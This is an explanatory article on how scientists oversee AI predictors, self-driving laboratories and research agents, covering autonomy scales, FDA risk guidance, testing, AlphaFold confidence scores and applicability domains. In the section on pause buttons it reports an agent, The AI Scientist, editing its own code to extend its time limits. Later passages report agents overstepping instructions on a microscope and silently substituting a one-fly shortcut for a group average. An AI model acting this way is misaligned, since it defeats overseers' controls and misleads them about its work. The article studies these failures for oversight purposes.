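# Human oversight of domain-specific AI systems in scientific research

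## What it means to oversee an AI system in research

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the structures of molecules, choose experiments, operate instruments and analyse data. Many of these systems are domain-specific, meaning that developers built them for, or restricted them to, a defined kind of task in one scientific field. Others are general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people use for many kinds of task. Human oversight means supervising an AI system so that people recognise its failures and correct them in time.

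What a supervisor has to look for depends a good deal on the kind of system, because the failures differ in severity. A false sentence in a literature summary is a nuisance, but King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a wrong command to a laboratory robot can damage equipment, waste scarce material or put people at risk.

### Four kinds of system

A single-task predictor maps one kind of input to one kind of output. AlphaFold 2, the best-known example, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its three-dimensional structure. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. King stresses how much people decide beforehand in such a system. They define the problem, choose the training data, set the form of the inputs and outputs, and decide what counts as success. A prediction changes nothing in the laboratory until a scientist acts on it, so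 the main decision for the person in charge is whether to rely on it.

An optimiser searches for the settings that maximise or minimise a measured quantity. Connected to automated equipment, it can run a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University used one such platform, PoLARIS, to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, the scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and the platform then varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes on average, which leaves little time for a person to approve each recipe.

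A domain agent has more latitude. An agent is an AI system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools. A domain agent works only with one field's tools, data and tasks, and is usually built on a general-purpose model. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected a domain agent to a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the substances in a mixture and measures the masses of their ions. The agent had to find which oxidant produced the most of an organic dye. It submitted samples for measurement, interpreted the data and ranked the oxidants within limits that a researcher had approved. AutoLabs, a domain agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, translates a chemist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Its safeguards include human review before execution, according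 to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

Scientists also use general-purpose agents for research, such as the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, follows a computational biology laboratory that tests both on ordinary jobs such as running an analysis, computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot. These agents can write almost any program, including ones unrelated to biology.

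The boundaries between general-purpose and domain-specific agents are not firm. A laboratory can turn a general-purpose agent into something like a domain-specific one by giving it chemistry software and blocking its other tools, but the resulting agent keeps many of the underlying model's behaviors.

### Where a person can act in the experimental cycle

Laboratory research of this kind repeats a cycle of designing an experiment, making the samples, testing them and analysing the measurements. A predictor such as AlphaFold supplies information to one stage. An optimiser or agent can link several stages, and each handover it automates removes a point where a scientist used to look at the work.

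The largest decisions come at the design stage. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, distinguish the search space (the variables and values allowed) from experiment selection (the choice of particular runs within that space). In most self-driving laboratories, people set the search space and software selects the experiments. Liu and colleagues' agent contributed to both. It proposed six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, and the team reviewed that design with experimental chemists before the campaign (a series of experiments towards one stated objective) went ahead.

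At the making stage, people still have to load materials, inspect samples and deal with mishaps. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) gave operators a camera view and a 3D mouse so they could correct faults by steering a robot arm remotely. The researchers staged three faults: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial that the operator had to pick up at an awkward angle. Because they staged the faults, the study doesn't show how often such faults happen, but it illustrates the work that "minimal human intervention" leaves for people.

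During testing, a person can restrict which measurement methods the instrument will accept, watch its status and stop it. During analysis, the person relies more on judgement to decide whether the instrument drew the sample properly and whether the signal comes from the intended product. The Toronto agent flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and organic chemists later confirmed its failure assignments and its reading of the spectra.

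Liu and colleagues identify the return from analysis to design as the step that currently needs a human in every iteration. In their system, the researcher instead approves the objective, method, samples and budget once, separately enables the agent to act, and can revoke that permission or stop the agent at any time. Otherwise, the agent proceeds without sign-off. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. A person can still intervene during such a stretch, but only if they are monitoring the agent.

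In the autonomous laboratories now in operation, humans still set the objectives, decide which hypotheses take priority, and accept or reject the evidence, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight", though people often use the terms as synonyms. They define control as operational work to prevent failures, done before or while a system runs. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against repeating them. They call the two together "supervision", which is closer to what most people mean by human oversight.

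Software that prevents a heater from exceeding a set temperature is a form of control, while a monthly review of failed runs is oversight. An alarm that alerts a chemist to an odd reading falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as preventive oversight, and note that it prevents anything only if the person alerted has a control to use. The distinction matters because a laboratory may have excellent records and regular reviews but still have no way to stop a run that is going wrong.

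Control requires somebody either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge its actions in real time. In a narrow application, developers can often write strict limits into software, as engineers do for fuel injector pumps, which operate too fast for any human to supervise. Such limits suffice without a person only if the designers have formalised every relevant part of the system and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Manheim and Homewood think that adequate controls are impossible to design, at least with current methods, if the context changes or the range of actions is open-ended.

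This is the best theoretical reason to expect a domain-specific system to be easier to oversee than a general one, but it is not decisive. Research deliberately explores the unknown, and a limit that covers every known hazard of a reaction may miss the hazard of an unexpected product. Liu and colleagues used a known reaction in their test, which made the limits easier to write than they would be in a search for new chemistry.

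Having a person approve a decision the computer has already made may add only what Manheim and Homewood describe as a veneer of oversight. But they think well-designed approval steps can work, provided the designers can give a substantive argument for how the person's judgement changes what happens.

### Why a pause button is not enough

Passi and Singh break effective oversight into four conditions:

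- Knowledge: the user understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the system's actions, including intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as the final output.
- Control: the user can direct the system, for example by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions and forbidding others.
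- Intervention: the user can step in soon enough to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the work.

Control is treated here as one component of oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood treat it as a counterpart to oversight. The two views are compatible in substance, and both pairs of authors hold that a chance to intervene is worth little by itself.

A user needs both observation and knowledge to use a pause button well. The evidence that something has gone wrong must be visible, and the user must know enough to recognise it as a sign of failure rather than normal operation. Otherwise, the user will press the button at random or, more likely, never press it. After pausing, the user needs both again to work out how much of the earlier work is sound before deciding whether to resume.

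Passi and Singh cite an example from The AI Scientist, an agent for automating machine-learning research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Sakana set time limits on the agent's experiments. When experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the agent tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A user watching a progress indicator would have seen only that the run was still in progress. To know to stop it, the user would have needed to see the edit and understand that the agent was not supposed to change the limit.

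Passi and Singh call the underlying problem the goal-plan-execution gap. A user supplies a goal, the model converts it into a plan, and software executes the plan. Each conversion can introduce a misreading. They report that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention, and sometimes control, and neglected the other two conditions. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and partly because buyers like agents that finish the job without interruption. A user who has to review every action also loses most of the benefit of delegating. Reliability can weaken oversight too, because people tend to stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

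The support for this framework is qualitative, drawn from fieldwork and earlier research, and does not include measurements of how much each condition contributes. However, intervention depends on knowledge and observation almost as a matter of logic, so that claim needs little measurement.

### Why a correct output is not enough

In many uses of AI, a verifiably correct answer is enough, but in research other scientists must also be able to examine how a result was produced, repeat the work and dispute it. A paper may state that the researchers "removed outliers", which involves deciding which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the conclusion could tolerate. A scientist who leaves such decisions to an AI agent delegates part of the judgement that makes the result count as evidence.

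Passi and Singh distinguish a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed way of doing a task, often validated by a scientific community, so that others can trust, reproduce or contest the results. Working is whatever the agent did to reach the goal in a given case, including shortcuts, substitutions and improvised steps that don't show in the final output. An agent's working can match a sound method, but nothing guarantees that it will. In one test in the biology laboratory, an agent produced an acceptable average for a group of flies using data from a single fly.

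Experiments can confirm some of an AI system's claims, such as a predicted property of a material, regardless of how the system reached them. Liu and colleagues confirmed the identity of their dye by synthesising an authentic sample and comparing its signals with those the agent had assigned, and that comparison holds even if the agent's reasoning was flawed. But most of what a study reports is not tested this way. In the same experiment, some oxidants consumed nearly all of the starting material but yielded far less dye than potassium permanganate did, so an agent that ranked conditions by consumption would have returned clean numbers and recommended the wrong conditions. Three other oxidant systems gave signals too close together to rank, given a measurement uncertainty of about 13%. A ranked list alone would have hidden both problems, and only someone who knew how the ranking was made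 could tell which parts of it to believe.

The problem affects the four kinds of system to different degrees. A trained predictor applies the same computation to every input, and an optimiser follows a search rule that its designers can write down, so scientists can study the procedure once and then ask whether it suits the case at hand. An agent may proceed differently each time it runs, so its user has to examine the particular run.

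### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Researchers grade autonomous laboratories on scales adapted from those used for self-driving cars. In Tobias and Wahab's version, Level 1 covers machines that assist with single tasks, such as liquid-handling robots, and Level 2 adds help with an intellectual task, such as writing a protocol. A Level 3 laboratory runs the whole experimental cycle on hypotheses that people supply, and needs people to step in only for anomalies. At Level 4 the system also revises its hypotheses in light of results. At Level 5 people provide high-level goals and the system does the rest. As of July 2025, they placed most self-driving laboratories at Level 3, a few at Level 4 and none at Level 5. Wu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, also name a handful of platforms at Level 4, including Adam, a robot that tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and A-Lab, which synthesises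 inorganic powders.

The same numbers have different meanings on other scales. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) grades biomedical facilities from 0 to 5, and *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes a scale for large shared facilities such as national laboratories.

| Scale | Where a self-driving laboratory sits | Status of the top level |
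|---|---|---|
| Tobias and Wahab | Level 3 or 4 | Not reached |
| King | Level 3 | No system matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist |
| Fox and Martens | Level 4, with some features of Level 5 | Shown in narrow domains only |
| *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* | Level 5 | Reached by A-Lab |

Most of the disagreement is about labels. A-Lab plans syntheses, carries them out and learns from the outcomes, but people give it the target compounds. Whether it counts as Level 4 or Level 5 depends on whether the scale includes choosing the target. Closed-loop experimentation towards an aim that people set is well established, and some systems in narrow fields also revise hypotheses. None of these sources describes a laboratory that picks its own research problems. Pharmaceutical Technology reports Tobias's view that some developers may be approaching Level 5, but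 this is informed opinion rather than a demonstration. A fluent plan is even weaker evidence, since *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) holds that a system has to show authority to act, feedback, recovery from errors and constraints before it earns a high grade.

The grade is of limited use to someone responsible for oversight because it records only how much the machine does without people. King wants reliability and risk reported separately for that reason. Manheim and Homewood add that such scales concentrate on who decides and who acts, while many failures of supervision begin earlier, when the human no longer understands the situation. A higher level is also not always the goal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* recommends that shared national facilities aim for Levels 3 and 4 rather than full autonomy. It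 treats full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk there, because a failure at one experimental station is expensive and every visiting team brings a different experiment.

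## Defining the task and testing the system against it

A supervisor recognises an error by comparing what a system did with what it should have done, so someone has to define the task in writing before the run starts. A full definition includes the question, the inputs the system may use, the form of the output, the acceptable methods, the amount of error the laboratory can tolerate, and the decision that depends on the result.

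### What a task definition has to settle

Passi and Singh describe a test task from the computational biology laboratory in which an agent labels moments of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg moving through the air). These labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, but a fly also moves its legs when grooming. An agent that had only the leg coordinates could label grooming movements as swings, and nobody reading the output would notice the error. The task therefore includes a file that marks the frames in which the fly is walking, and the agent may label only those frames. For a trained predictor, the permitted inputs should also stay within its applicability domain, the range of inputs on which its predictions have proved reliable.

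The form of the output also matters because programming languages number items differently. Python starts from zero and MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. If the task definition specifies how to number the frames, a checker can catch the shift by comparing a few labels with the video.

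The acceptable method is harder to define, because science usually allows more than one. The laboratory's own rule smooths the leg's speed and counts the leg as planted when the speed falls below a cut-off. The lead researcher, called Ryo by Passi and Singh, didn't want to make that rule compulsory, since a trained classifier might work as well. He cared that any method used the right signal, correctly prepared, at the right frames. A definition can state conditions like these without prescribing a single method, and they would also rule out the agent that computed a group average from a single fly.

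The amount of error a task can tolerate depends on how the result will be used. The measurements in Liu and colleagues' dye experiment were precise enough to rule out a poor oxidant, but not to choose between two that perform similarly. The task definition therefore has to state early which decision the result will inform, because that determines how strict the rest of the definition must be.

### Context of use and the FDA framework

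FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model's output is credible in that context.
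5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The context of use is a written statement of the question a model answers and the role its output plays in a decision. It must specify whether other evidence, such as an animal study or a laboratory measurement, will also inform the answer. FDA uses this to determine the model's influence, then combines that influence with the consequence of a wrong decision to rate the model risk. The agency illustrates this process with two hypothetical cases.

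| | Monitoring trial participants | Filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose of Drug A? | Do vials of Drug B meet the fill volume specification? |
| What the model does | Predicts each person's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial for wrong fill levels |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample of vials from each batch |
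| Model influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

A badly filled vial can cause a medication error, so the consequence is high in both cases. The vial model gets the lower risk rating only because someone also measures the volume independently. A laboratory can therefore reduce the risk of relying on a model by adding an independent check, which is often cheaper than improving the model.

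The risk rating then determines how much testing the model needs. FDA wants test data that are independent of the data used to build the model, for example from a different trial or different production batches, and it wants confidence intervals on every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. If the model falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, supply more training data, put controls around the model or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow the context of use or give it up.

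The guidance is non-binding and was still listed as a draft on 30 June 2026 on FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA and the European Medicines Agency also jointly issued ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, which take a risk-based approach over a product's whole life.

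The draft excludes drug discovery, and with it much of the research in which scientists use predictors and agents. Discovery laboratories can still apply its reasoning. A predictor that ranks 500 candidate molecules has modest influence over the best 50 if chemists will measure them anyway, but much more over the other 450, which nobody will look at again. However, the case for the framework is theoretical, since the guidance reports no trial of whether companies that follow the steps catch more errors.

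### Building tests from the laboratory's own work

The computational biology team turns its ordinary jobs, such as updating a results file or documenting a workflow, into test tasks that an agent can attempt. The team sets the conditions and criteria in advance, and can then rerun each task with different agents, new versions of the same agent or different prompts. Team members inspect the outputs, logs and traces afterwards instead of watching the agents work, and ask whether a scientist would accept the way the agent did the job.

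The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes a benchmark for which teams of experts wrote questions based on scenarios from their own research projects, and colleagues then reviewed the questions. A laboratory's unpublished work has a further advantage as test material, because the answers are less likely to be in the model's training data.

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent run succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. An agent that works nine times in ten therefore gets through ten consecutive runs only about 35% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a system that fails one run in ten would still pass 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 clean runs can't rule out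 a failure rate slightly below 10%. A laboratory that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred needs about 300 clean runs to rule out a higher rate with similar confidence.

Few laboratories can afford 300 runs on a real instrument. Zhu and Cai suggest testing in stages, beginning with recorded or simulated data. The next trials use inert materials, conservative limits and a separate measurement of what happened. An expert then supervises limited procedures, repeated often enough to reveal the ordinary failures. After that, the testers deliberately introduce faults, such as sensors that disagree or an instrument that has lost its calibration. The system should get more time unattended or more freedom in its experiments only after these stages. This proposal has not been tested as a protocol, but it would let a laboratory do most of its runs in the early stages, where they are cheap.

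### The dispute over prompts

The biology team argued early on about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions, ready-made functions for reading the data and background on the task.

Rachel, who supervised the project, asked her colleagues, "What does cheating mean to us?" She worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, because the scientists would have done the thinking and the agent would only have to assemble the pieces. A minimal prompt leaves more of the method to the agent, which makes its wrong assumptions easier to see. But an agent that has to guess the laboratory's file conventions may fail for reasons that have little to do with scientific competence.

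Ryo compared a minimal and a maximal prompt in a small experiment. He expected the agent to explore more with the minimal prompt and so produce more text. In that trial, the agent instead used more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) with the maximal prompt, which made it more expensive, but it also performed slightly better.

The choice between a minimal and a maximal prompt depends on what the laboratory wants to find out. If colleagues will use the agent, the laboratory should test the prompts that they would write. Those will vary, and Passi and Singh note that other scientists shouldn't have to spell out every detail before an agent is useful to them. The team therefore treated success across different wordings and repeated success with one wording as separate questions. If the laboratory will always supply the same detailed instructions, as in a fixed analysis pipeline,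 the maximal prompt is part of the system, and a minimal prompt would test something that nobody plans to use.

The people checking the agent's work need the full task definition, whichever prompt the agent gets. Rachel's worry applies to what the agent reads, so a long marking scheme reveals nothing if the agent never sees it.

### Answering questions and running an instrument

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that a model's score on questions about a field predicts how well it can work in that field's laboratories. They built AILA, an agent that operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. AILA's planner passes each job to one of two sub-agents, one that runs the microscope and one that analyses the data.

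The researchers wrote 100 tasks for the real instrument. They classed 56 as basic, such as changing a setting, and 44 as advanced, such as capturing an image and then calculating the surface roughness. They tested AILA with four language models in turn, with three attempts at each task. People checked the logs and the microscope's software by hand, and verified friction and roughness values with a separate program.

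| Model | Trials with an error (of 300) | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Wrong sub-agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%) |

GPT-4o, the best of the four, scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the instrument's documentation, but 33.3% on analysis tasks and 23.3% on tasks that combined the two.

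The finding about question-answering is based on the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had outperformed other models on earlier question-and-answer benchmarks in materials science but did clearly worse than GPT-4o on the microscope. The two were close on documentation tasks, where Claude scored 85.3%. Claude's main problem was repeatedly passing jobs to the wrong sub-agent, a mistake that has little to do with knowledge of materials. Mandal and colleagues tried Claude in a second software framework and got consistent results, so they attribute the weakness to the model.

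This evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers didn't give the four models a question-answering test, and the conclusion depends heavily on one model's change of rank. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the error rates don't describe current agents. The narrower conclusion is still believable. Operating an instrument takes skills that exam questions don't test, such as passing work to the right tool and writing code that runs, and a laboratory has to test those skills directly.

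The study also shows why the task definition should specify which methods are acceptable. GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7% of trials. In one case, the agent was asked only to change the cantilever, the small beam that carries the tip, but it also made potentially risky tip movements. Some runs in which GPT-4o or another model departed from its instructions still ended with a correct result, so a test that scored only results would have passed them.

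The same group later found a similar problem in agents' reasoning. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers annotated every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks and found that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them and made claims without supporting evidence in 53%.

### A-Lab and the meaning of success

Careful testing doesn't help if the laboratory has chosen the wrong criterion for success. In November 2023 the developers of A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for inorganic powders, announced that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation, according to the abstract on QxMD. Software interpreted the outcomes, and so determined which attempts counted as successes.

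It based those decisions on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software can compare the measured pattern with the pattern expected from the target. The comparison can be ambiguous because compounds with similar structures can give very similar patterns, and the peaks overlap when a powder contains several compounds.

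After publication, other researchers questioned whether the diffraction data identified the compounds unambiguously and whether the materials were new. The developers replied in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), which Zhu and Cai date to January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the reanalysis. They dropped one of the 41 compounds because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They confirmed 36 of the other 40, but the diffraction data alone were inconclusive for the remaining four. This lowers the success rate on the original 58 targets from 71% to 62%.

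They also explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original title included the phrase "accelerated synthesis of novel materials", and the corrected title replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

By the developers' account, the software did rather well, since the manual check agreed with it in 90% of cases and the other four are unresolved rather than wrong. The larger faults were in the humans' definitions. They hadn't said plainly to whom the materials should be new, and they had counted a diffraction match as proof that a compound existed, a standard that some of their peers didn't accept. FDA's demand for independent test data should catch overlaps like the compound in the training data. A-Lab also learned from its results as it ran, so a wrongly scored success could have influenced later choices as well as the final count.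 Zhu and Cai now cite A-Lab as evidence that such a system can be integrated, without relying on its count of new materials.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. Zhu and Cai divide that configuration into the model, the software around it (such as prompts, memory, tools and rules for retrying), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that gives it authority. Changing any of the last three can alter the result even if the model stays the same. Mandal and colleagues reran ten of their tasks with GPT-4o, giving a single agent all the tools directly. The success rate was 58%, compared with 70% when specialised sub-agents shared the work. Ten tasks are too few to show which design is better. In another trial, the same model went from partly to fully completing a friction experiment over five versions of the prompt.

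Version locking means recording the exact version of each component and preventing it from changing unnoticed. For example, Mandal and colleagues used the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 22 October 2024 and set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. The name "GPT-4o" doesn't include a date, so anyone repeating the study couldn't tell from the name whether they had the same model. For physical systems, Zhu and Cai would also record the configuration and calibration of each device. A laboratory that runs a predictor on its own computers can keep the same copy for years. But a laboratory that rents a general-purpose model depends on the provider to keep the old version available, which is one reason such models are harder to test in this way.

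FDA warns of data drift, in which a model's performance changes because new inputs differ from its training data. A new raw material supplier or a replacement detector could cause drift even if the software is locked. For models used in drug manufacturing, FDA therefore wants companies to write down which performance measures they will monitor, how often they will check them and what will trigger a retest. After a change, the company may have to repeat part of the credibility plan, and how much depends on the model risk and the effect on performance.

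A research laboratory can do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping its test tasks and a few well-characterised reference samples. Running the reference samples before and after an instrument changes shows whether the measurements have moved. Rerunning the test tasks after the model or a tool changes shows whether the agent still does the work acceptably, provided that somebody reads the traces as well as the scores. It helps to change one thing at a time, since a laboratory that updates its model and recalibrates its microscope in the same week won't know which change caused a difference in the results. The drawback of locking is that a laboratory that never updates keeps every fault that the developers have since fixed.

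## Confidence scores and the limits of valid use

Testing a system in advance measures its average performance, but a scientist usually has to decide whether to trust a single output. Even if a predictor is right nine times in ten, the scientist still needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. Some systems attach a confidence score to each output for this purpose. Developers can also describe the inputs that a system handles reliably, so that users can recognize inputs outside those limits before acting on the answer.

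### What AlphaFold's two scores measure

AlphaFold 2 gives every residue (each amino acid in the protein chain) a score from 0 to 100 called the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT). *Fold or flop* explains that, during training, one part of the network learned to predict how well the distances between atoms in a predicted structure would match those in the experimental one. The score is therefore itself a prediction and, like the predicted structure, can be wrong.

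The European Bioinformatics Institute's training page *pLDDT* divides the scores into four bands: very high (above 90), confident (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). Above 90, both the protein's backbone and its side chains are usually accurate. Above 70, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured how far residues in each confidence range lay from their positions in published crystal structures. They give distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

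| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But one in ten residues in the top band is still badly placed by the standards of drug design. Some of the disagreement arises because proteins are flexible, as two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms also differ by a median of 0.3 Å.

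The table also shows that accuracy varies considerably within the published "confident" band. The AlphaFold database colours the whole band light blue and the band below it yellow, so a residue scoring 71 looks much more reliable than one scoring 69. RBVI, the University of California, San Francisco group that makes the viewing software ChimeraX, discourages this colour scheme for that reason in *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*.

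When AlphaFold gives a region a very low confidence score, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the region has no fixed structure in nature or has one that AlphaFold lacked the information to find.

pLDDT is also a local measure. A protein often consists of several compact domains joined by flexible linkers, and AlphaFold can predict each domain well while placing them wrongly relative to each other. Predicted aligned error (PAE) covers this. For each pair of residues X and Y, it estimates how many ångströms out of place X would be if someone laid the predicted structure over the true one so that they matched at Y. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of a DNA repair protein, mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1. Its two domains appear close together in the picture, but the PAE between them is so high that their relative position is essentially random. A biologist who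 looked only at the picture and the pLDDT colours might conclude that the domains touch.

### Where high confidence is misplaced

A system that gives a bad prediction a low confidence score is working as intended. Wrong structures with high scores matter more for oversight, because nothing prompts the user to check them.

Some of these errors occur because a protein's structure can depend on its conditions. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape alone and folds only when it binds its partner. AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded form with high confidence. The bound structure was in its training data, so the prediction is reasonable for the bound protein, but the user may be asking about the protein alone.

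Others are errors of detail. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predicted side chains in moderately to highly confident regions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures. They found that 20% had a different conformation from the published model, and that 7% of all the side chains clearly contradicted the data. The rate was also 7% among the 733 residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, so the predictions were no more reliable for the functionally interesting parts of a protein than for the rest.

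Later versions fixed some of these problems and introduced others. The review *AlphaFold3* describes tests on artificial proteins made of perfect repeats. AlphaFold 2 often gave them an implausible coiled structure with high confidence, while AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, did so less often and with lower confidence. But AlphaFold 3 did poorly on proteins that can switch between two folds. Researchers generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins and obtained only seven of the switched structures.

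AlphaFold 3 also sometimes predicts structure in disordered regions. Earlier work had found that these false structures usually receive low confidence scores. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) compared its predictions with DisProt, a database of proteins with disordered regions, and found exceptions. It classed 22% of residues as hallucinations, but that figure includes both high confidence where DisProt records disorder and low confidence where it records order. Only the first error would mislead a user into trusting a false structure.

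Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, deliberately altered the inputs to models that predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They replaced every residue in the binding site, in one version with bulky phenylalanines that should have filled the pocket completely. Across 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 still placed the ligand in its original position in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly. The error was common even when confidence was high. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the model kept the ligand in place in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% when the site was intact.

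Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, mutated 200 proteins in ways chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With a fifth of the residues changed, the average AlphaFold 3 ranking score was still 0.62, and users commonly treat a score above 0.6 as high confidence. Feldman and colleagues compared the predicted mutant structures only with AlphaFold's prediction for the original protein, so they can't say how many are wrong, but it would be surprising if so many badly damaged proteins kept their shape.

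Scientists could run these tests because they had access to the models. According to Scientific American, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a more powerful model called IsoDDE in February 2026 and kept it proprietary. Outsiders can read its 27-page technical report, but they can't give the model a ruined binding site and see whether the score drops.

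### Applicability domain and the OECD principles

In most of these failures, the input differed in some important way from what the model had learned from. Chemists met the same problem long before deep learning, in models that predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging whether such a model is fit for regulatory use. The model should have:

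1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact property it predicts and the experimental conditions that property refers to.
2. An unambiguous algorithm, so that others can reproduce the prediction.
3. A defined domain of applicability.
4. Appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data, how stable it is when those data change, and how well it predicts new cases.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

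The third principle requires the developer to state the limits of valid use, such as the chemical families and the range of molecular weights that the training data covered. Stating these limits also makes the accuracy reported under the fourth principle easier to interpret, because measured accuracy applies only to molecules like those tested. The fifth principle applies only "if possible", and many modern predictors cannot meet it.

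For a simple linear model, a user can check the domain with a calculation called leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each training molecule, a column of ones, and a column for each descriptor (a number that describes the molecule). The vector x holds the same entries for the new molecule. Leverage measures how far the new molecule lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. The usual warning threshold is 3p/n, or three times the average leverage of the training molecules, where p is the number of columns in X and n is the number of training molecules.

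Suppose a chemist predicts the boiling points of alcohols from the number of carbon atoms, c, using the ten straight-chain alcohols with one to ten carbons. The average is 5.5, and the squared distances from that average add up to 82.5. With a single descriptor, the formula reduces to:

h = 1/10 + (c − 5.5)²/82.5

With two columns and ten molecules, the threshold is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. An alcohol with seven carbons has a leverage of 0.13, well inside the domain. With 11 carbons the leverage is 0.47, which is still acceptable although the molecule is longer than any in the training data. With 12 it is 0.61, just over the threshold, and with 14 it is 0.98.

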